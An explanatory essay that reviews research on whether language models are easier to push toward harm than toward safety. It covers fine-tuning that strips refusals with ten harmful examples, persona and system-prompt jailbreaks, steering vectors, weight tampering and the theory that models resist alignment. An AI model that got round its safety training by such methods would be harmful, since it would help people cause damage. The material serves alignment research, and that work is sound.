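# Why pushing language models toward harm seems easier than pushing them away from it

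## How models are made safe, and what it means to push them in a direction

A large language model is a program that produces text, and the companies that release one usually train it to refuse requests for harmful help. Experimenters have repeatedly found that a little further training, or a series of examples in the prompt, can undo much of that refusal, although building it took a large training effort. Pushing these models toward harm therefore looks easier than pushing them away from it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists the ease of undoing safety training among the field's unsolved problems, and adds that nobody understands well why what large models learn in pretraining is so hard to change.

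### From raw text to an assistant

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In pretraining, the network predicts tokens across a huge text collection, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the error (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). The result is a base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of developing one openly published model family, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

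A base model continues text. Anwar and colleagues write that because web text contains a great deal of undesirable material, a base model can repeat stereotypes, leak private information and explain illegal activities. But base models can also refuse harmful requests, so it is too simple to treat them as the harmful end of a scale and the finished assistant as the safe end. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that, of 200 harmful requests, a Qwen base model refused 97.5%, a LLaMA base model 47.5% and a Ministral base model 29.5%. Recent pretraining collections may already leave out harmful text or include examples of safe answers.

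Safety training comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write good answers to sample requests, including refusals of harmful ones, and the model being trained learns to predict those answers. Preference methods instead use comparisons between answers. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators choose the better of several answers, and a separate network called the reward model learns to predict their choices. An algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more probable, within limits that preserve the model's language ability. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and adjusts the weights directly from pairs of answers.

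Developers also have to keep the model from refusing everything. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers safety training in many languages, mixes ordinary instructions into the training data because the safety data almost always pair short requests with refusals. Its preference pairs also include both benign and harmful prompts. An attacker who wants compliance doesn't need this balance, since a model that complies with every request meets the attacker's goal.

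The size of the training effort depends on what one counts. Türkoğlu gives the computation behind InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI, in petaflop/s-days (one is the work of a machine that does a million billion operations a second for a day). Pretraining took 3,640, supervised fine-tuning 4.9 and reinforcement learning 60. For the larger Olmo 3 model, base training took about 47 days and everything after it about nine. Safety seems to be a small part even of those nine days' work. In the data for the smaller reasoning model, it accounts for about 90,000 of 2.27 million supervised prompts and about 11,900 of 200,000 preference prompts. That model's safety score was 65.8 after the supervised stage, 67.7 after the preference stage and 70.7 at the end.

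Ninety thousand prompts is still a lot more than a handful. But one developer chose that number while also teaching mathematics, coding and conversation, and we can't infer from it the smallest number that would have worked.

### Four ways to push a model

*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) uses "steerability" to mean the extent to which a model's behaviour can move along a given dimension. Researchers commonly move a model's behaviour in four ways.

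The simplest way to push a model in a direction is to put an instruction in the prompt. Miehling and colleagues placed statements of principle, such as one about the importance of kindness, before a question, and a single statement noticeably shifted the answers. Instructions can also push models away from harm. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a prompt alone made models' text less toxic, and when the models were continuing toxic text, the reduction was greater in larger models.

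Examples in the prompt work differently, by showing the model a pattern of behaviour to continue. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Türkoğlu cites the early model GPT-3, whose accuracy on a set of trivia questions rose from 64.3% to 71.2% when the prompt included worked examples. GPT-3's developers left open whether such examples teach the model a new task or help it recognise one seen in pretraining.

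Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a comparatively small dataset, which changes its weights. A few examples can be enough to alter many kinds of behaviour, not only harmful ones. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) examined the view that models gain nearly all their knowledge in pretraining and that later training only brings it out. They measured a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it when given access to the model's weights. They could not compute that length exactly, but any working program gives an upper limit, and programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of their tests, which covered mathematics, translation and instruction following. Making a model harmful with a small dataset is therefore only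 weak evidence that harm is the easier direction, unless we also know how much data it takes to push the model the other way.

The last method acts on the network while it runs. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) describes making a steering vector by feeding the model pairs of contrasting inputs, recording the differences in its internal activations, and extracting from them a direction to add back in later. In principle, adding the vector strengthens the behaviour and subtracting it weakens it. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), one such vector reduced harmful assistance from 51% to 23% in one direction and, with a somewhat smaller push, raised it to 58% in the other. The method does not always work in both directions. In a model without safety training, contrasting harmful with harmless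 requests gives no direction toward refusal, because the model agrees to both.

The four methods have no common unit of effort. Nobody can say how ten sentences of instruction compare with ten training examples or a vector at half strength, so a fair comparison between pushing a model toward harm and pushing it away has to use the same method for both.

### How researchers score harm

Most of the evidence consists of harmful compliance rates. A model's harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that it fulfils, and many papers call it the attack success rate. The requests come from a benchmark, which is a fixed, published list. HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, has 400 requests in its test set. The rate depends heavily on which requests the list contains. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found compliance of 14.7% on requests about trafficking and 85.7% on requests about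 surveillance.

Someone also has to decide what counts as fulfilling a request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used a five-level scale from explicit refusal to full compliance, and counted the third level, partial compliance, and above as harmful. People rated the answers in that study, but reading thousands of answers is expensive, so most studies use a second language model, called the judge.

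Judges vary in reliability. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four of them with 6,642 human labels and found them on average only slightly better than chance. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used one of those four, Llama Guard 3, and found that it agreed with the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 answers. Much of the gap probably comes from the samples. *A Coin Flip for Safety* took only answers that another judge had already marked as harmful, which leaves out the plain refusals that are easy to classify. All five errors in the smaller study overcounted harm. The larger study also found inflated success rates, though these are to be expected in a sample of answers already marked as harmful.

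The choice of judge, which decides whether an attack succeeded, can change which of two models looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an attack on two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a rule-based judge, the measured success rate was 24% against Haiku and 40% against Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, it was 64% against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet.

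A program that refused every request would have a harmful compliance rate of zero, so a low rate does not by itself make a model good. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) therefore also measures the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Across 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B complied with 0.30% of harmful requests and refused 11.12% of harmless ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B complied with 29.71% and refused 0.26%. Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1%, so a low rate on one does not require a high rate on the other. If an experiment reports only a drop in harmful compliance, the model may be refusing more of everything.

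Older work measured toxicity, meaning rude or hateful language, with a classifier that reads a text and returns a number. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call one such tool, Perspective, the de facto standard. The service will run until 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that researchers will have trouble repeating the older experiments exactly. The usual procedure, which *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (2022) followed, is to draw 25 continuations of each prompt and report the average toxicity, which describes ordinary behaviour, and the expected maximum, which describes the worst case.

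### Three claims that often travel together

"Harm is easier than safety" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The claim that pushing a model toward harm is easier can mean that harmful behaviour takes less work to reach. Testing this requires measuring the work in each direction, such as the number of training examples needed to shift a model's behaviour a fixed amount toward harm and the number of similar examples needed to shift it back by the same amount. Comparing an attacker's fifty examples with all of a developer's training would be misleading, because that training also served other purposes and may have included more safety data than necessary.

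The claim that models are easier to push toward harm can be about stability, meaning that safe behaviour, once in place, gives way more readily than harmful behaviour does. To test this, an experimenter applies the same disturbance to a safe model and a harmful one, ideally by training both on data unrelated to harm, and measures which drifts further. Stability is different from the effort needed to install a behaviour, because a behaviour that takes thousands of examples to install might then survive thousands more.

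The claim can also be about security, where a defender has to prevent every attack from succeeding because an attacker needs only one success. This calls for a worst-case measure. *Mood Matters* (2026) uses one, counting an attack as successful if the model complies in at least one of ten tries. Suppose a model complies with a request 2% of the time and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one harmful answer is then 18% in ten tries and 87% in a hundred. The chances of getting at least one refusal from a harmful model that refuses 2% of the time are the same. The attacker's advantage is real, but it comes from needing only one success, and it would exist even if the model were equally easy to push in both directions. Repeated tries also give a faulty judge more chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that attacks built on heavy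 resampling benefited disproportionately from such errors.

### Headroom and the choice of scale

Even a well-designed comparison of effort needs a way to tell whether two changes are the same size. For example, a safety-trained model that complies with 2% of harmful requests can move 98 percentage points toward harm but only 2 toward safety. Because this remaining distance, called headroom, is so small on the safety side, almost any experiment that measures change in percentage points will find that pushes toward harm have a larger effect.

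Changes in a rate can also be measured in log-odds. The log-odds of a rate p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which is zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above. At 2%, the log-odds are −3.89. A move from 2% to 50% and a move from 50% to 2% are equal and opposite in log-odds, as they are in percentage points, but a change of one percentage point is a larger change in log-odds near 0% or 100% than near 50%.

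| Move in harmful compliance rate | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 50% | +48 | +3.89 |
| 50% to 2% | −48 | −3.89 |
| 2% to 0.04% | −1.96 | −3.89 |
| 2% to 98% | +96 | +7.78 |

The third row is the hardest to measure in an experiment. If a push toward harm raises a model's compliance rate from 2% to 50%, a push toward safety that is equally strong in log-odds would lower it from 2% to about one request in 2,400. A benchmark of 400 requests is too small to measure that rate. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe answers cannot measure it either, because it would report 2% compliance for a model that never complied.

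Log-odds are useful for measuring a push because they relate directly to how a network scores its options. The final layer produces a score, or logit, for each option, and when there are two options the log-odds equal the difference between their scores. A steady push on that difference moves the percentage a lot in the middle of the range and barely moves it near either end. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) accordingly measures steering by the change in option logits on multiple-choice questions. However, a compliance rate averaged over hundreds of different requests only roughly follows this pattern, and log-odds have no finite value at exactly 0% or 100%. They are also the wrong scale for damage. Harm to the public depends on how many answers are harmful, so the rise from 2% to 50% matters far more than the fall from 2% to 0.04%, even if the pushes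 are equal in log-odds.

A model can have more headroom toward safety than toward harm. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) measured a harmful compliance rate of about 70% in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a released assistant model, so the rate could rise by only about 30 percentage points but fall by about 70. Miehling and colleagues built their steerability index around each model's unsteered baseline to separate the effect of a lopsided starting point from resistance that persists even when there is room to move. A raw change in behaviour mixes the two.

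Researchers have proposed five explanations for the asymmetry. The first is that pretraining outweighs safety training because it uses far more data, so further training easily moves a model back toward its earlier behaviour. The second is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and a model that gets past them continues much as its base model would. The third is that safety depends on a narrow part of the network. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) raises this possibility after finding that steering toward traits such as openness also changes compliance with harmful requests. The fourth is that a model infers from its context which character to play, and a few harmful examples are strong evidence that the character is harmful. The fifth is that safety-trained models start near the safe end of the scale, and most experiments push them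 only toward the harmful end.

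## The experiments that made harm look like the easier direction

Two kinds of experiment made it seem easier to push language models toward harm than away from it. In the older kind, researchers gave a model the start of a sentence and measured how toxic its completion was. In the newer kind, they fine-tuned a safety-trained model on a small dataset and counted how many harmful requests it then fulfilled.

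### Finishing toxic sentences

For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from a collection of English web text, 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective classifier's toxicity scale. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 of these prompts were toxic by themselves, meaning they scored at least 0.5 out of 1. Five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, then continued each prompt 25 times. All five were base models, so the results describe text prediction before any safety training.

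The study's main measure is expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity was 0.75 after toxic prompts and 0.52 after innocuous ones. It produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the innocuous ones. The other models had similar results.

Gehman and colleagues found that 48% of innocuous prompts led the small version of GPT-2 to produce toxic text at least once in 25 tries. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, drew one continuation per prompt from the same model, and only 4.2% of those following innocuous prompts were toxic. If every innocuous prompt carried that same risk, 66% of them would yield at least one toxic text in 25 tries. The measured 48% is lower, which suggests that the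 risk is concentrated in some of the prompts.

The researchers then tried to make GPT-2 less toxic. Blocking a list of swearwords and slurs lowered the share of innocuous prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation only from 48% to 43%. Further training on about 150,000 non-toxic documents lowered it to 23%. A method called PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the network's internal state as it writes, lowered it to 17%. But PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2, and the researchers drew only ten continuations per prompt for it, which made a toxic one less likely to turn up. For toxic prompts, no method got the share below 49%. Gehman and colleagues wondered whether toxic examples are more salient to a model and therefore harder to unlearn, an early version of the idea that models are easier to push toward harm than away from it.

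Their own data allow a partial test of it. For comparison, they also trained GPT-2 on an equal number of toxic documents. The table shows the share of cases with at least one toxic continuation in 25, and the log-odds calculated from those shares.

| Prompt | GPT-2 | After non-toxic training | After toxic training | Log-odds change, non-toxic | Log-odds change, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 9% | 93% | −1.61 | +3.29 |
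| Innocuous | 48% | 23% | 77% | −1.13 | +1.29 |
| Toxic | 88% | 59% | 96% | −1.63 | +1.19 |

With no prompt, toxic training had about twice the effect of non-toxic training. With innocuous prompts the two effects were nearly equal, and with toxic prompts the non-toxic training had the larger effect. Only 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's pretraining data scored as toxic, so the toxic documents differed far more from what the model had already seen. This probably gave toxic training an advantage even when the number of documents was equal. GPT-2 also had no safety training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a finished assistant would respond.

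Newer assistants do better on the same kind of test, though far from perfectly. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are further trained to act as assistants. For Llama 3.1 8B, the toxicity probability fell from 20.3% in the base model to 2.6% in the assistant after innocuous prompts, and from 98.8% to 62.8% after toxic ones. The paper defines this measure loosely, so the differences are more informative than the levels. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested four Llama and Qwen assistants on ToxiGen, a set of statements written to express prejudice without swearwords, and found that they gave toxic answers to between 33.7% and 39.5% of the prompts.

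Detoxification has also improved. Surana and colleagues tested DExperts, which favours words that are more likely under a model trained on clean comments than under one trained on toxic comments. It removed all the toxic continuations in their sample of ordinary prompts and left 1.5% on ToxiGen, but generating text took ten times as long.

### Good persons and bad persons

By 2023 researchers were usually testing safety-trained assistants, which they could push with an instruction. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT to speak as one of 90 personas and collected over half a million answers. In the main test, they asked it to say something bad about a country, religion, profession or similar subject, and recorded the most toxic of five answers. The average toxicity score was 0.06 for "a good person", 0.11 with no persona, 0.40 for dictator personas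 and 0.62 for "a bad person".

The two simplest personas are about as close to equal and opposite as wording allows, and the bad one moved the score ten times as far. But the score had far less room to fall than to rise. The bad persona covered 57% of the distance to the top of the scale and the good persona 45% of the distance to the bottom, a much smaller difference. The request also favored the bad persona because it already asked for something negative. When the request was only to continue sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, the bad persona raised the score from 0.09 to 0.42 and the good persona left it at 0.09, a gap that the smaller room to fall doesn't fully explain.

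In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on newer models. They used 1,200 toxic prompts from the same dataset and varied the system prompt, the standing instruction a developer places before a conversation. It was either neutral, encouraged toxic language or forbade it. The percentages below are shares of toxic continuations, and the log-odds changes are again calculated from them.

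| Model | Neutral | Encouraging | Forbidding | Log-odds change, encouraging | Log-odds change, forbidding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.3% | 28.1% | 6.6% | +1.60 | −0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.3% | 63.9% | 21.5% | +1.50 | −0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.3% | 67.2% | 10.2% | +2.02 | −0.87 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.0% | 19.3% | 1.0% | +1.16 | −2.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 3.8% | 1.0% | +0.18 | −1.19 |

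In percentage points, four of the five models moved further toward toxicity than toward safety. In log-odds, only the three Qwen2.5 models did, while Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B moved further toward safety. Several of the prompts encouraging toxicity were elaborate role-plays, while those forbidding it were only a sentence or two long. That mismatch should have favoured toxicity, which makes the Qwen3 and Llama results more striking. Some models therefore respond asymmetrically to instructions, but this isn't a general property of safety-trained models.

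### Ten harmful examples

The most often cited result comes from fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained assistants. One was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through a paid service, and the other was Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone can download. They trained each on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. To test the models, they wrote 330 new requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5. The harmful compliance rate counts only answers rated 5, so it excludes partial compliance.

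In separate runs, the same researchers used harmless datasets that developers commonly use to make models more helpful. Alpaca and Dolly contain ordinary instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains conversations about images.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
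| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models now complied with harmful requests in general rather than repeating ten memorised answers. The researchers also designed ten examples that put obedience first but had no openly harmful content. Fine-tuning on these had a similar effect, raising compliance from 0% to as much as 87.3% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% in Llama-2.

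Qi and colleagues contrasted these datasets with the thousands or millions of examples used in the models' safety training, and concluded that current methods make relatively surface-level changes. This isn't a fair test of the two directions, because it compares an attacker's dataset with all of a developer's training. The speed of the change is still remarkable, since ten examples did nearly as much damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo as a hundred did.

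In one follow-up test, they mixed refusals of harmful requests into the 100 harmful examples before fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. Harmful compliance fell from 91.8% with no refusals to 72.1% with ten, 26.4% with 50 and 23.0% with 100. If equal numbers of harmful and safe examples cancelled out, compliance would have stayed near 1.8% with 100 of each. The harmful examples therefore had the larger effect, though by much less than the 91.8% result would suggest.

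The comparison was also not quite fair, because GPT-3.5 Turbo already refused nearly every harmful request. Training on refusals therefore had few prediction errors to correct at the start, while the harmful answers contradicted the model's predictions. If the model had started out complying with every request, training on the harmful answers would have had few errors to correct instead.

### Harmless data and newer models

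The results for Alpaca, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct are in some ways stranger than those for harmful examples, because nobody was trying to make the models harmful. The models lost less of their safety than they did with harmful examples, even though these datasets contain far more than a hundred examples. Training for longer on Alpaca did not reliably increase the loss. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models may forget some of their safety training, or that learning to be more helpful may conflict with learning to refuse. The loss could occur whether or not safety depends on a small and easily disturbed part of the network.

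The loss recurs in later work. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites four papers from 2024 and 2025 that found weaker safety after fine-tuning on harmless instructions. Kini and colleagues found something similar for toxicity when models learn to write out their reasoning before answering. In three Qwen2.5 models, supervised training on worked reasoning raised the average toxicity score from 24.0% to 41.9%. (The paper's summary gives the starting figure as 17.7% because it averages in two models that have no counterpart with this training.) The retrained models also responded much less to system prompts that forbade toxic language. In the 7B model, such a prompt lowered the score from 32.6% to 27.6% before the training but changed it by less than one point afterwards.

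But models given harmless training are not always more toxic. The same study tested four models that had learned to reason from a stronger model's output, and their toxicity scores all fell between 15.7% and 23.3%. Each was compared with an ordinary assistant of the same size. Two were more toxic than their comparison models. The other two, whose comparison models had the highest scores, were less toxic than theirs. Any change that brings models to a middling level of toxicity will appear to reduce safety in models that start out very safe and improve it in the others.

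*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test of deliberate removal of safety, covers 21 models with downloadable weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B whose developers had tried to make safety harder to remove. The researchers applied nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmful data, fine-tuning on harmless data and direct changes to internal activations. For each combination of model and method, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 based on whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is, so the score is not a compliance rate.

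All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74 under the limit on lost ability. Without that limit, some models appeared harmful but were too badly damaged to give much practical help. Hossain and colleagues therefore confirm on newer models that someone who controls the weights can remove safety training and keep most of a model's ability. But they were studying security, so they looked for the most damaging of hundreds of attempts on each model and ran no matching search for the training that would make a harmful model safest.

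### The push that nobody tried

Detoxification research has the opposite gap. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, used prompts from RealToxicityPrompts to test a steering vector on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 2B. In the Llama model, steering a random half of the tokens achieved more than 95% of the toxicity reduction achieved by steering all of them. The researchers note that someone could reverse the vector to make a model more toxic, but they measured only the reduction.

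Neither line of work applied an equal push toward safety to a model that was already harmful. Gehman and colleagues came closest by training in both directions, but they started from a base model. The persona, system-prompt and fine-tuning studies all started from assistants that were already fairly safe. The missing experiment would take a model like the GPT-3.5 Turbo that complied with 88.8% of harmful requests, train it on ten refusals, and measure how far the rate fell. If the rate dropped back to 1.8%, ten examples would be enough in either direction, and the ease of removing safety would reflect how easily fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour in general.

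## The view that pretraining outweighs safety training

One explanation for these results is that pretraining uses much more data than safety training. On this view, a few harmful examples succeed because they send the model back toward behaviour that pretraining established much more firmly.

### How much later training adds

The superficial alignment hypothesis, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues examined, is a mild form of this idea. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023 in *LIMA* after finding that 1,000 examples could turn a base model into a strong instruction follower. They held that later training teaches a model which formats to use with people but little new knowledge. Other researchers have since adapted base models by changing less than 1% of the parameters, or with only a carefully written prompt.

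Critics took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model close to its best possible performance. Raghavendra and colleagues, and separately Lambert, found that many tasks require far more examples. Chen and colleagues retrained only a model's output layer and found that this wasn't enough for mathematical reasoning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the original hypothesis never specified how good performance has to be, so their own version measures the length of the program needed to reach a target score. Without adaptation, the base models they tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the largest model to 72.2%.

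The same experiments also show that post-training has a substantial effect. The base version of SmolLM3, a small open model, needed about 6.2 gigabytes of added information to reach its best mathematics score. In the post-trained models, adding more than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference.

None of these tasks involved refusing harmful requests. The hypothesis also doesn't imply an asymmetry by itself. If refusal is a format that a model can learn from a few examples, a few examples should remove it and a few more should bring it back. Pushing a model toward harm is easier only if something draws it back to its pretrained state and that state is harmful.

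### A theorem about which data give way

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to return to their earlier state, a tendency they call elasticity. They define a model as elastic if a simple procedure can return it nearly to that state with far less data than was used to train it away. They call the data used to train it away alignment data, which includes safety data.

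Ji and colleagues treat a trained model as a compressor of all its training data at once, and they measure its fit to each dataset by how far it can compress that dataset. Their argument relies on the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave probability p, which is one bit at a probability of 1/2 and ten bits at 1/1,024. Training lowers the average number of bits per token, so as the model gets better at predicting a text, it needs fewer bits to store that text.

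Their idealised compressor arranges all possible answers in a branching tree, cuts the tree off at a depth that increases with the model's size, and gives the shortest codes to the most frequent answers. It has only one set of codes for all the data. Suppose there are N₁ tokens of pretraining data, N₂ of alignment data and N₃ of some further data, and that an answer has the frequencies p₁, p₂ and p₃ in them. Its frequency in the combined data is

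p = (N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + N₃p₃) / (N₁ + N₂ + N₃)

The largest dataset therefore has by far the most influence on the codes.

The theorem describes what happens when someone adds a little further data, with N₃ much smaller than N₂ and N₂ much smaller than N₁. If k is the ratio N₁/N₂, the fit to the alignment data worsens about k times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. For example, with 2 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 20 million of alignment data, adding 200,000 tokens of other data worsens the fit to the alignment data about 100,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. Harmless data can have this effect if they differ from the earlier data, which would explain why Qi and colleagues saw refusals weaken after training on harmless instructions.

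Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining and alignment datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. Stiffness stands for the size of a dataset, and stretch stands for the change in KL divergence between the model's predictions and that dataset. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For example, if the pretraining spring stretches by a thousandth of a millimetre, the alignment spring stretches by ten centimetres. The comparison isn't exact, because a spring recoils when released, but a model's weights change only with further training.

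### Training backward and training forward

In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues tested resistance, their term for a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. They fine-tuned each of three base models on a dataset split into three equal parts, and saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, after each part. They had the checkpoints answer new prompts and trained each one on another's answers. Training the second checkpoint on the first one's answers moves it back toward the base model, while training the first on the second's answers moves it further away. The table shows the training loss, or prediction error, for these two checkpoints.

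| Dataset | Llama-2-7B, back / forward | Llama-2-13B, back / forward | Llama-3-8B, back / forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.1589 / 0.2018 | 0.1772 / 0.1958 | 0.2540 / 0.2573 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) | 0.1909 / 0.2069 | 0.1704 / 0.1830 | 0.2118 / 0.2256 |
| BeaverTails (safe answers) | 0.2730 / 0.2809 | 0.2419 / 0.2439 | 0.2097 / 0.2156 |

The backward loss was lower here and in all 18 comparisons between the other pairs of checkpoints. This consistency is the result's main strength, but the gap is smallest on safe answers, the dataset that matters most for safety. Averaged over the nine comparisons for each dataset, the forward loss was 20% higher than the backward loss on Alpaca, 13% higher on TruthfulQA and 6% higher on safe answers. Two comparisons with Llama-3-8B account for most of that 6%, and the other seven average about 2%.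 The smallest gap on safe answers, between a backward loss of 0.2320 and a forward loss of 0.2327, could easily be noise.

A lower loss also has more than one possible cause. Loss depends partly on how predictable the target text is, so the earlier checkpoint's answers may simply have been more regular. The later checkpoint had also already trained on everything the earlier one had seen, while the earlier one had to learn something new. Any model trained in stages might be easier to return to an earlier stage than to move to a later one, whatever its pretraining data contained. The experiment also measured loss rather than behaviour, so it doesn't show how many examples a model needs to start or stop refusing.

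### The rebound test

The second experiment comes closer to measuring behaviour. It tested rebound, a fine-tuned model's fast return toward its earlier behaviour when it is trained in the opposite direction. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The positive and negative examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one version, and safe and unsafe answers in the other.

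Models trained on more positive examples started with better scores but dropped faster when the negative training began, and ended up with worse scores than the others. The decline then levelled off. The researchers interpret the steep drop as the rebound of a model that is far from its pretrained state, and they think the decline slows because the model has nearly returned to that state.

The researchers also tested whether model size and the amount of pretraining strengthen the rebound. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' scores dropped faster at first and more slowly afterwards. Later checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, showed the same pattern in a comparison of checkpoints at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens of pretraining. On film reviews, the pattern also appeared in a 72-billion-parameter model, in TinyLlama checkpoints from as early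 as 0.1 trillion tokens, and when direct preference optimization replaced ordinary fine-tuning in the negative stage.

Of these results, the TinyLlama one supports the theory most strongly, because the amount of pretraining varies while model size stays the same. But a checkpoint with more pretraining is usually also a better model, and better models may learn faster from any data, including negative examples. This could also explain the result for the larger Qwen models. Part of the difference between models with many and few positive examples could come from their starting scores, since a higher score can drop further.

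The theorem also doesn't predict the effect of adding more positive examples. Ten times as much alignment data makes k ten times smaller, which in the spring comparison means a stiffer alignment spring that should stretch less. A return to the pretrained state also wouldn't explain why the models with the most positive training ended up lowest, because all the models should then have ended up at the same level. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found something closer to such a return. Their models quickly went back to their baseline however long the first round of training had lasted, whether they had been trained to be harmful or safe.

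### Measuring the return to the base model

If elasticity is right, even harmless fine-tuning should make an assistant's predictions more like those of its base model. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning two assistants on sets of 3,000 harmless Dolly instructions. One set contained the examples with the largest gradients, which would change the weights most. Another contained examples with moderate gradients. The table shows how far each fine-tuned model was from its base version and from the original assistant, along with its harmful compliance rate.

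| Model and examples | KL divergence from base model | KL divergence from original assistant | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, before fine-tuning | – | – | 2.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, middling gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, before fine-tuning | – | – | 3.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, middling gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |
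| LLaMA-3.1-8B, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |

In both models, the examples that damaged safety the most also left the model closer to its base version, as elasticity predicts. This is better evidence than the resistance test because it measures distance from the pretrained model directly. However, the LLaMA model trained on the largest-gradient examples lost a good deal of safety without moving far back toward the base model. Its harmful compliance rose almost fivefold, but it was still much closer to the original assistant than to the base model.

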